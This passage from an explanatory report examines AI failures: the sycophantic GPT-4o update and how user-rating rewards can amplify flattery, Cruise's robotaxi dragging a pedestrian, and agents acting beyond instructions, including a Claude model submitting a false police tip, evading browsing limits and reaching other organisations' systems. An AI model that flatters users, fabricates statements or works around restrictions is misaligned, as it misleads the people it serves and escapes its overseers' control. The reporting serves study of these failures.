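Politics probably mattered too, since the bot was a convenient example of a predecessor's waste. The city kept using AI elsewhere. City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* describes, for example, a pilot of AI traffic sensors that the city was expanding.

None of this explains the errors. "Functionally unusable" is a judgement about the result, and the budget gap would have been the same if every answer had been correct. The transcripts and the audit suggest that the main problem was unreliability. The city wanted accurate answers from its own documents and often didn't get them, and there is no sign that the bot was pursuing another goal. The filter may have been a specification failure, if the city's rule for staying on topic excluded questions it wanted the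 bot to answer, but the rule isn't in the public record.

### Is the case obsolete?

GPT-3.5 Turbo probably produced the chatbot's March 2024 answers. The model is now several generations old, so one could dismiss the episode as a product of early technology.

This is fair for some of the errors. A current model is much less likely to read a rule about reporting tips and conclude that the employer may keep them. Newer models are also better at recognising when a passage doesn't answer the question, and some can run further searches by themselves. Such a system might have looked beyond the business pages and found the city's rule on vouchers.

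The audit's measurements come from the summer of 2025, after the city had moved to GPT-4o. The auditors found that 7% to 15% of questions still did not get an accurate answer. These figures are hard to compare with the 2024 results because the city had also added the 311 articles and apparently narrowed the range of questions the bot would take. The journalists had also chosen their questions to test the bot, while the audit's percentages come from ordinary use. The auditors did retry questions from the press reports, and the examples they give are refusals and inconsistent answers rather than illegal advice. The upgrade may have removed the worst errors, or a stricter filter may have turned false answers into refusals. GPT-4o is now an old model, so the audit can't show how today's best models would perform.

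Other failures came from the deployment, and a better model would not have fixed them. If a filter rejects a question about trash before it reaches the model, the model's capability doesn't matter. The same is true of the sensitivity to "nyc" if that arose in the search. A model that answers faithfully from an out-of-date page will still give the wrong rule. A new model also would not have changed how the office counted accuracy or made the office ask the same question twice.

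The city offered the bot as a way for business owners to avoid fines, but warned them to check everything it wrote. An owner who follows that advice has to read the linked page anyway, so the bot serves as a search engine with unreliable summaries. The Markup found, however, that the bot often gave no links.

Cities can also choose a design that limits what can go wrong. Ted Ross, the chief information officer of Los Angeles, told Offenhartz that his city closely curated the content of its chatbots, which did not use large language models. Such bots can still give outdated answers and can't handle many unexpected questions. But for rules on tips or vouchers, a city could have a lawyer write and approve the answer in advance, so the bot would only have to find it.

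## The ChatGPT update withdrawn for flattery, 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Three days later it began restoring the previous version because the new one flattered users and encouraged them in bad ideas. OpenAI acted much faster than New York, whose chatbot stayed online for almost two years after journalists exposed its errors. But a rollback is much easier than a closure, because the company already has a replacement and the product keeps running.

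OpenAI described the sequence of events in its postmortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update began rolling out on Thursday 24 April and reached all users on Friday. By Sunday the company had decided the model was misbehaving. Late that night, staff tried to reduce the flattery quickly by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. The full rollback began on Monday and took about 24 hours. On Tuesday the chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it was complete for free users and would follow for paying users, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*.

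By then users had posted many examples, two of which CNN (2025) reported. One user claimed to have sacrificed three cows and two cats to save a toaster, and ChatGPT replied that this wasn't wrong and only revealed what the user valued. Another said they had stopped taking their medication and begun a spiritual awakening, and ChatGPT answered, "I am so proud of you." The software developer Simon Willison's (2025) favourite example was a user's proposal to sell excrement on a stick, which ChatGPT called "genius". *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a more serious case, in which someone feigning an eating disorder asked for affirmations about hunger and ChatGPT wrote them.

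Several of these users were joking or testing the model, and screenshots can't show how often it behaved this way in ordinary conversations. OpenAI didn't say how often it happened either, but it did confirm that the model had fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse, as well as flattering them.

### How reward signals can produce flattery

Companies train a chatbot's model in stages. The model first learns to predict text and then to imitate good sample answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, it writes answers to a prompt, and each answer receives a score, called a reward signal. The training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI combines several signals, based on things such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, and gives each signal a weight in the total.

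The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down is useful because it usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. Other changes included fresher data and better use of ChatGPT's memory of a user. In OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check.

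An invented example shows how this could happen. A user asks about a business plan with a serious flaw. A frank answer points out the flaw and scores 0.8 on the main signal but only 0.4 on predicted user ratings. A flattering answer scores 0.5 on the main signal and 0.9 on ratings. The total depends on how much weight the ratings get:

| Weight on user ratings | Weight on main signal | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
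| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 100% | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 80% | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| 40% | 60% | 0.64 | 0.66 |

With a 20% weight on ratings, for example, the frank answer scores 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.72. Suppose two engineers each propose a change that adds 20 percentage points to the weight on ratings. Each engineer tests their own change alone and finds that the frank answer still wins, but when the company adopts both changes, the flattering answer wins.

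The flattering answer's reward is only 0.02 higher, but training can turn a small difference in reward into a large change in behaviour. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses an idealised version of the process, in which training multiplies the probability of each answer by *e*^(*βr*), where *r* is the reward and *β* is the strength of the optimisation, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If the two answers were equally likely at first and *β* is 50, the model flatters about one time in a thousand with a 20% weight on ratings and 73% of the time with a 40% weight.

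Shapira and colleagues prove that weak optimisation increases flattery when agreeing answers earn more reward on average than correcting ones. Under strong optimisation, a few flattering answers with extremely high rewards can increase flattery even if correcting answers earn more on average. They trace such reward gaps to raters who prefer agreement, and found the gaps to be common in their experiments. This shows that the mechanism OpenAI described is plausible, but not that it operated in April 2025.

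Meta has tested a similar change on real users. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained three versions of the company's chatbot that differed only in how much weight training gave to the predicted chance that the user would leave a heart emoji. The weights were 0, 0.1 and 0.3, alongside 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, hearts rose by 9.7% with the moderate weight and 28% with the high one, while the helpfulness score fell by 4% and 16%. The chatbot's tone became more cheerful, and the version with the highest weight sometimes ended conversations unprompted, because users often leave a heart when saying goodbye. The researchers didn't measure flattery, but their experiment isolates the effect of the weight. OpenAI's account can't, because it describes several changes made at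 once.

The April update had a flaw in its specification because thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are a proxy target, as the investigation labels were in Amsterdam. The resulting flattery was also misaligned behaviour, because OpenAI had already instructed its models not to be sycophantic in its Model Spec, the document that sets out how they should behave. Users' intentions are less clear, since the ratings came from them.

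### Why the checks before release missed it

Some expert testers had felt that the update was slightly off, despite its good results. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone gave a much more specific warning, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. The team found the new version, known internally as HH, too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with excessive praise. According to three employees, the team opened a chat channel to discuss the version's sycophancy.

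OpenAI released HH anyway, and later called this the wrong decision. Its safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users, and it hadn't told its testers to look specifically for flattery. It also had no launch test for flattery, although its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

The good results included an A/B test, in which a company gives different versions to different groups of users and compares their reactions. HH did best, and four employees said that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. But this test could hardly have caught the fault, because flattery would have improved the result. Training had pushed the model towards answers that people like when they read them, and the test measured much the same thing.

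Meta's experiment has the same problem in measurable form. The version with the most hearts had the lowest helpfulness score, so a company that chose by hearts alone would have launched the least helpful of the three. Han and colleagues also found that, across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, their heart-predicting model's score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts during live tests. They present this as a reason to trust the score, but it also means a live test of hearts adds little independent information about a model trained on that score.

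Controlled experiments also show that people like being agreed with. *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026) reports on a study of 2,405 people that Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues published in Science in March 2026. After one conversation with a flattering AI, participants were more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise to the other person in a conflict. They also trusted that AI more and wanted to use it again. *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026) describes an experiment by Hall and Hart in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot. They enjoyed it more when it agreed with them, but felt they learned more when it challenged them.

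The timing of feedback made this worse. OpenAI admitted in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Someone who gets a glowing review of a business plan can press thumbs-up immediately, but may need a year to find out that the plan was bad.

Trial users liked the update, yet the public was mocking it within days, probably because the two groups used it differently. The trial averaged over ordinary conversations, while the people who complained were posting the most extreme replies they could find. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe these critics as OpenAI's most vocal users. The average user may well have preferred the update even on the day OpenAI withdrew it.

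A better trial would have used a measure that flattery couldn't improve. For example, OpenAI could have described each of a set of quarrels to the model twice, once from each person's side, and counted how often it told both people they were right.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to let behaviour problems block a release even when the A/B test results were good. It also planned to offer some updates to volunteers first and to announce even subtle changes.

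The rollback was only a partial fix. It made GG, a version from late March, the default again for hundreds of millions of people. Altman wrote that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't go back further because it would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

The larger change came with GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI had a grader score the model's answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports sycophancy scores, where lower is better, of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model on a fixed set of test conversations. In early tests on real traffic, sycophantic answers were 69% less common for free users and 75% for paying users.

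These are big improvements, but OpenAI doesn't say whether the same kind of grader produced both the training reward and the test results. If it did, the model may partly have learned to satisfy the grader, much as HH learned to satisfy users. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former chief technologists of US government agencies, warns of flattery skilful enough to escape detection. Some outside evidence supports OpenAI. Stanford psychiatrists and the non-profit Common Sense Media compared the two models that October and found GPT-5 better at recognising mental health problems, though it missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations.

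The commercial pressure remained. The same month, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

### Flattery in later models

Studies from 2026 suggest that flattery has become less blatant but is still common when people ask for personal advice. Cheng, Jurafsky and colleagues gave 11 models about 2,000 stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Most commenters had said the writer was in the wrong, yet the models sided with the writer 51% of the time, according to Lee. In one of the study's examples, reproduced by The Decoder, a user was planning some passive-aggressive behaviour. GPT-5 helped with the wording, while Google's Gemini called the plan hurtful.

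Anthropic looked at real conversations in which people asked its model Claude for personal guidance. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026). Claude flattered most on subjects where there is often no agreed answer to check its response against.

Researchers disagree about where the tendency comes from. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of fairly small open models, from ones that had only learned to predict text to finished assistants. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a suggestion such as "I think the answer is B", and measured how much the suggestion changed the probability the model gave each answer. It had an effect in every model, including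 those that had only learned to predict text. In a second test, they objected to the model's answer without giving a reason. The text-prediction models mostly kept their answers, while every finished assistant changed its answer more often.

So later training can't be the whole explanation. A company that removed every reward for agreement might still have a model that defers to its users. The study is about factual answers, though, and praise for a bad business plan may have other causes.

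Making a model stubborn isn't a solution either. *SycoBench-600* (2026), a set of 600 multiple-choice questions, measures whether assistants accept correct suggestions as well as whether they resist wrong ones. The seven assistants it tested varied widely, and an assistant's willingness to change an answer didn't guarantee that it did so when it should.

### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that the company reversed the decision within 24 hours because so many paying customers objected. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who wrote, "I cried all morning," and compared the old model to a friend.

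Attachment was only one reason users objected to losing GPT-4o. Of the 1,482 posts in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), 27% expressed a relationship with the model, such as companionship. Other users had built their work around GPT-4o and lost it without notice, or thought that paying customers should be able to choose their tools. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) covers roughly 57,000 posts and classes almost 10% of them as about user rights and the governance of AI.

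OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026, though developers could still use it in their own software. OpenAI (2026) said that newer models offered the warmth people had missed and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. If that figure counts all users, it understates demand, because OpenAI had restored the model only for paying subscribers. Some users tried to build their own versions before the deadline, according to *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

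OpenAI didn't cite flattery as a reason for retiring GPT-4o. But *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026) reports that it was still the company's highest-scoring model for sycophancy and was at the centre of several lawsuits over self-harm and delusions. Either the score or the lawsuits could have influenced the decision.

### How far to trust OpenAI's explanation

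Willison compared the postmortem to a good report on a service outage, and it is unusually candid. A company gains little by admitting that it overruled its own testers, so that admission is probably true. The employees who spoke to the New York Times also blamed the weight given to answers that users liked. But they may have been repeating the company's internal diagnosis, so their agreement is better evidence that OpenAI believed its explanation than that the explanation is correct.

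Outsiders can't test how much the thumbs signal contributed to the flattery. OpenAI has not published the model or its weights, and Georgetown Law found that the company had released no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged any independent verification. Only OpenAI can retrain the April version without the thumbs signal and measure how much flattery remains, and it has published no such result. It wrote only that the changes "may have played a part".

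The explanation also doesn't cover some facts well. If the thumbs signal was new in April, it can't account for the flattery in the March version. But OpenAI said in its first statement that it generally uses thumbs ratings to teach its models, so it is unclear how new the signal was. The system prompt may have contributed too. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, wrote that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects, and Willison suspected a line telling the model to match the user's "vibe". The postmortem mentions the system prompt only as part of the remedy.

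OpenAI published both of its accounts after users had complained in public, so they cover the kind of failure that users find ridiculous and share. But users who believe the flattery have no reason to complain about it. Earlier, in March, Altman and other leaders had received emails from people who were having incredible conversations with ChatGPT and felt that it understood them as nobody ever had. The New York Times later found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with the chatbot, though it couldn't show how many of them flattery had caused.

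## Cruise's driverless taxis, 2023 to 2024

On 2 October 2023 a driverless taxi in San Francisco ran over a pedestrian and stopped. It then pulled over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a company mostly owned by General Motors (GM). Three weeks later California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and the company never resumed driverless rides.

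Outsiders can follow this failure almost second by second, unlike ChatGPT's flattery. Cruise (2024) published two reports it had commissioned, one by the engineering firm Exponent on the technical causes and one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on the company's dealings with regulators. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) merged their timelines and drew safety lessons that were outside the scope of both reports.

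### The collision

The taxi, with nobody inside, was waiting at a red light next to a Nissan with a human driver. When the light turned green, both cars drove towards a pedestrian who was crossing the far side of the intersection against her signal. She walked through the taxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the taxi, and the Nissan's driver fled.

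| Seconds from the taxi's impact | Event | Taxi's speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −7.9 | Pedestrian steps into the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
| −2.9 | Nissan hits her | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the taxi's lane | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | Taxi's software orders braking and steering | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | Taxi hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | Taxi stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | Taxi starts to pull over | up to 7.7 mph |
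| 8.8 | Taxi stops for good | 0 |

The taxi's sensors had picked her up 38 seconds before the impact, and the software had correctly classified her as a pedestrian. Nearly five seconds before the taxi's impact, the software's predictions of where she and the Nissan would go were consistent with a collision between them. But the software only checked whether either would get in the taxi's way. After the Nissan hit her, the software tracked her only intermittently. When the taxi finally braked, it was responding to an unidentified object in the road.

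Exponent concluded that the taxi might not have been able to avoid hitting her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision, and that a human driver probably couldn't have. The first conclusion is hard to reconcile with Exponent's calculation that braking 0.78 seconds before the impact would have been early enough. The Nissan hit her about two seconds before that point. A human driver might need all of that time to react to something unexpected at night, but a computer shouldn't. Koopman adds that the taxi more than doubled its speed while she was crossing its lane, although California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

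### Why the taxi moved again

After an impact, the software used its latest information about nearby objects to estimate which part of the car had been hit. By then the pedestrian was so close to the front of the taxi that its laser sensors detected only her raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the taxi and recorded a side collision.

Cruise had programmed different responses to different collisions. After a frontal collision like this one, the taxi should have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was. After a side collision, which the software rated as less severe, it was supposed to pull over into the outermost lane. The taxi was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge. As a result, the software didn't classify its position as a suitable place to stop, and the taxi set off again a twentieth of a second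 after stopping.

Pulling over is usually sensible because other cars can run into a vehicle stopped in traffic. The industry calls the resulting state a "minimal risk condition", but Koopman points out that the term only means a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not necessarily to a minimum.

The pedestrian's legs were visible to a side camera the whole time, but the software detected them only briefly and didn't identify or track them. The taxi stopped because her body made a wheel slip, and a software check for mechanical trouble responded to the mismatch in wheel speeds. Without that check, the taxi might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

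Both the software's perception and its rules were at fault. The existing rules would have kept the taxi still if the software had located the pedestrian correctly. But the software treated every unidentified object as a possible person when choosing how to respond to a collision, so Cruise had built a car that could hit what might be a person and drive on without establishing where that person was. Exponent found no hardware or software fault that could have contributed, and wrote that an attentive human driver would have investigated before moving. Cruise wrote in its recall notice that the taxi could pull over when this "is not the desired post-collision response", which is close to a definition of specification failure.

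Suppose, hypothetically, that in 1,000 side collisions, pulling over at once prevents ten minor secondary crashes but results in one person being dragged. A company that counts crashes would consider the rule safe and keep it, but one that weighs injuries probably wouldn't. The rule also relies on the car's sensors when they are likely to be least reliable, because someone is pressed against the car or underneath it.

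Cruise could have avoided most of this trade-off by making the taxi wait for help. Its remote assistance staff in Arizona connected within five seconds of the impact, but the taxi was already moving. Koopman suggests that earlier criticism for blocking traffic may have encouraged Cruise to move its taxis out of the way quickly. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) names a second precaution, keeping a safety driver in the car while the technology was still developing.

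### An incomplete account

Even the exhaustive internal investigation couldn't establish exactly what the remote staff saw that night (Fortune, 2024). Interview notes from the following week record that one operator had seen the pedestrian on the bonnet and heard bumps, and that another had seen the taxi pulling over. Cruise nevertheless first classed the event as a minor collision, and the 14-second video it had that evening didn't show the dragging.

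By the next morning, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging, according to Quinn Emanuel. Cruise then met the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars. Staff planned to play a 45-second video of the whole event and let it "speak for itself". The internet connection was poor, so the regulators may not have seen the whole video, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging.

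That afternoon Cruise showed the same video to San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials, this time without technical problems. The officials had it replayed several times and asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath it. Cruise said yes. Viewers could therefore notice the dragging in the video, but only if it played properly.

Cruise's written reports to NHTSA, one day and ten days after the crash, also omitted the dragging. The company gave journalists a video that ended before the taxi hit the woman. Its leaders were preoccupied with correcting early news reports that had blamed the taxi and left out the Nissan. The correction was fair, but it covered only the part of the event in which the Nissan's driver was most at fault.

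Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead. It had interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors but no regulators. The firm was working for both Cruise and GM, and Smith (2024) notes in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that its report doesn't cover GM's internal discussions. Koopman recommends assuming that both commissioned reports show Cruise in the best possible light.

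Federal prosecutors later accused Cruise of more serious misconduct than Quinn Emanuel had found. In November 2024, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

### Suspension, penalties and GM's exit

The DMV suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October 2023. It cited the danger of the taxi's behaviour and Cruise's failure to disclose the second movement, which the department had learned about from another agency. Cruise paused its driverless service in every city a few days later. On 2 November it recalled the driving systems of 950 vehicles to change their software. Cruise said the new version would have kept the taxi still.

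Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned and nine other executives lost their jobs, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Cruise also laid off 24% of its staff. In 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over the incomplete crash reports. It had offered $75,000 to settle with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides, but paid $112,500. With the criminal fine, these penalties came to about $2.1 million, a small sum compared with the more than $10 billion GM had spent on Cruise.

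GM announced on 10 December 2024 that it would stop funding robotaxis. It cited growing competition and the considerable time and money needed to expand the business. It planned to use Cruise's technology and staff to develop driver assistance for privately owned cars.

The collision is not part of either reason, but it probably strengthened both. By then Cruise had gone more than a year without a driverless service while its competitor Waymo expanded. Before GM's decision, Koopman wrote that the poor disclosure, more than the collision itself, was arguably the main reason Cruise had to shut down its operations. This plausibly explains the length of the shutdown, because a company that regulators distrust will find it hard to get a permit back. But the DMV also judged the cars unsafe and might have suspended the permits even after full disclosure.

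### What companies must report

Authorities could punish Cruise's omissions because the United States has required crash reports from makers and operators of automated vehicles since 2021. Few other AI systems are subject to a comparable reporting requirement. The current rules, in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect that June and cover both driverless systems and driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed while a human supervises.

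A crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. The company must report within five days of learning about a crash in which someone died or went to hospital, a vehicle hit a pedestrian or cyclist, or an air bag inflated. For driverless systems, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle needed towing. Companies must report less serious driverless crashes monthly if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the driverless vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved. Fines can reach $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

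The earlier version required the first report of a serious crash within one day and had no damage threshold. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* gives an example of a crash that companies no longer have to report, in which another vehicle hits a driverless car and causes less than $1,000 of damage, with no other serious consequences. Most such crashes are probably uninformative, but a series of them could be an early sign of a defect, because a car that brakes for no good reason may get hit from behind.

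NHTSA publishes the reports as data files every month. Companies may ask it to withhold the software version, whether the car was operating in conditions it was designed for, and the written narrative, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. These fields are among the most useful for working out why a crash happened. For instance, the fact that a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian would have belonged in the narrative.

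In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA expected about 5,400 driverless crash reports a year and said it planned to make its crash-reporting order a permanent regulation. It declined to collect data on near misses or total mileage because this would burden companies and because the order is meant to warn of defects early, not to compare companies. It also rejected independent verification of each report, partly because checking would delay the reports. It therefore relies on police reports, complaints and news coverage to notice an omission like Cruise's.

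At the time of the collision, California separately required companies testing or operating driverless cars to tell the DMV within ten days about any collision that caused damage, injury or death. The DMV posted the individual reports online. Companies also filed yearly figures for test miles and "disengagements", times when a test car's automated driving ended because of a failure or because the safety driver had to take over. The utilities commission collected and published data on passenger trips. These data gave the public some information about exposure, which the federal order doesn't provide. However, disengagement counts depended on each company's judgement and didn't cover cars in commercial service.

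### Waymo's freeway pause

On 11 November 2026, three years after suspending Cruise, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that the cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones. *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (Campbell, 2026) reports that one had also tried to pass a Highway Patrol vehicle that was slowing traffic.

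Waymo then paused freeway rides in other states too, for the second time that year. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). Its taxis kept running on city streets, and Waymo said tests with trained specialists would continue (see EconoTimes, *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction*, 2026, for both sides of the order). Carscoops reported on 30 November that the company had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix.

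Waymo has paused one feature and may well bring it back. The case also differs from Cruise's because the regulator acted on near misses. Waymo said nobody was hurt and no collisions occurred. If so, the federal order didn't require it to report these events. The public accounts don't establish why the cars entered the closures. They may have failed to detect the cones, or detected them and misjudged what they meant.

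### Turning incidents into rates

Waymo's main evidence for its safety is a comparison with human drivers. Fortune reported in November 2026 that, according to Waymo's analysis, its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver up to June and had been in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

Suppose comparable human drivers would have had 1,000 injury crashes over 270 million miles, a rate of 3.7 per million miles. An 82% reduction would leave 180 crashes, or 0.67 per million miles. Chance might easily move the 180 up or down by 25 or so, which is far too little to explain the difference from 1,000.

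Cruise had much less data. It said the October collision was its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. With only one injury, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one per 0.9 million miles to one per 200 million. Vogt called the collision an "extremely rare event", but Cruise had driven too few miles to show whether that was true.

Even Waymo's 270 million miles are too few to compare death rates reliably. The US has roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so average driving would produce only about three deaths over that distance. A difference of one or two deaths would be very weak evidence about Waymo's safety.

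The human crash rate used in the comparison is also uncertain, because people don't report every minor crash. Analysts have to estimate the missing ones, and a high estimate makes the driverless cars look better. They must also match the human data to the roads, times of day and weather in which the driverless cars drove. Waymo chooses these methods and has a strong interest in the result. Outsiders can check its crash counts against the federal reports, but those reports don't include mileage.

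An average can also hide a specific problem. Waymo's 270 million miles cover several software versions and were probably driven mostly on city streets, so the cars could be much safer than human drivers overall and still handle freeway construction badly. Until someone got hurt, each trip through a closed lane would slightly lower the injury rate, because it would add miles without adding an injury.

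## AI agents that acted beyond their instructions, 2025 to 2026

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a command line. The model chooses an action, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses the next action. This loop sometimes runs for hours. An agent can therefore delete the wrong file itself, rather than just telling someone to delete it as a chatbot might.

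An owner can withdraw an agent's permission to use a tool and still keep the model. In 2026, Anthropic switched off live internet access in its internal tests, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, paused its riskiest cyber tests. Neither step took a model off the market. Tests are a borderline case of deployment, but these agents had reached real websites and people who had not agreed to take part.

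### A shop that lost money

In spring 2025 Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the result as a failure. The agent had instructions to make a profit and not go bankrupt. It could search the web, message customers, set prices, keep notes, and pay staff from the evaluation company Andon Labs to restock the shelves.

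The agent found suppliers for unusual products quickly and refused orders for sensitive or harmful items. Otherwise it ran the business badly. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online, and the agent only said it would keep the request in mind. For a while it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. It also offered Anthropic employees 25% off, although they made up about 99% of its customers. When someone pointed this out, it announced an end to discount codes, but within days it offered them again.

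The shop's net worth fell over the month. The steepest drop began with an employee's joking request for a tungsten cube, which made metal objects popular with customers. The agent bought a lot of cubes and priced them below what it had paid because it quoted prices without researching them.

Anthropic blamed many of the errors on poor tools and instructions, and said that learning and memory were also substantial problems. It speculated that training as a helpful assistant had made the model too willing to grant requests. That would explain why it gave discounts that worked against its goal in the shop. The pricing and payment errors look more like unreliability. Many customers also immediately tried to make the agent misbehave, so a shop with more typical customers might have lost less.

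A harder episode to classify began on 31 March, when the agent described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist. When a real employee corrected it, the agent threatened to find another restocking service. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff objected that it had no body, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. Its notes then recorded a meeting that never happened, in which the team explained the confusion as an April Fool's joke.

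The agent had been inventing people and events since the previous day, so that last note was probably another invention, though read alone it could look like a cover story. Anthropic doesn't know what set off the episode. Andon Labs later gave the agent better tools, and the shop continued.

### Unintended actions on real websites

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic disclosed cases in which its models had taken unintended actions on real websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four groups: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form, reaching data that required a token or a fee, and evading limits on the models' own browsing tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. The company judged the real-world impact minimal. It didn't name the organisations,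 partly at their request, so outsiders mostly can't check that judgement.

On 18 July, a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was making up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. One page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia had a police tip form. The model submitted a statement that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" in the area, although the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions told it never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they didn't rule out submitting forms.

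Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, 72 days after Claude submitted it. Anthropic told the police on 7 October. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police then found the submission in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators. They called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Nearly all of that delay came before detection. Anthropic had a record of the submission from the day it happened but didn't find it until someone searched the logs.

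Anthropic describes most of the October cases as "persistence", meaning that a model that can't complete its task works around a restriction instead of stopping. The false tip doesn't seem to fit that description, because no restriction blocked the model. It had to perform some task on the page, and it did so by inventing a witness statement. The instructions were vague, but few people would have read them as permission to mislead a murder inquiry.

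The company said it was changing its training and kept Haiku 4.5 on sale. It also turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these".

Anthropic had already disclosed more serious cases. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security exercises. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents in its first search, which covered about 141,000 transcripts. In August it found the fourth, from January 2026, which that search had missed.

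Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four incidents, and no others as severe. Most owners could not search nearly this widely, but the result depends on one Claude model's judgement of what other Claude models did.

### The UK AI Security Institute's test

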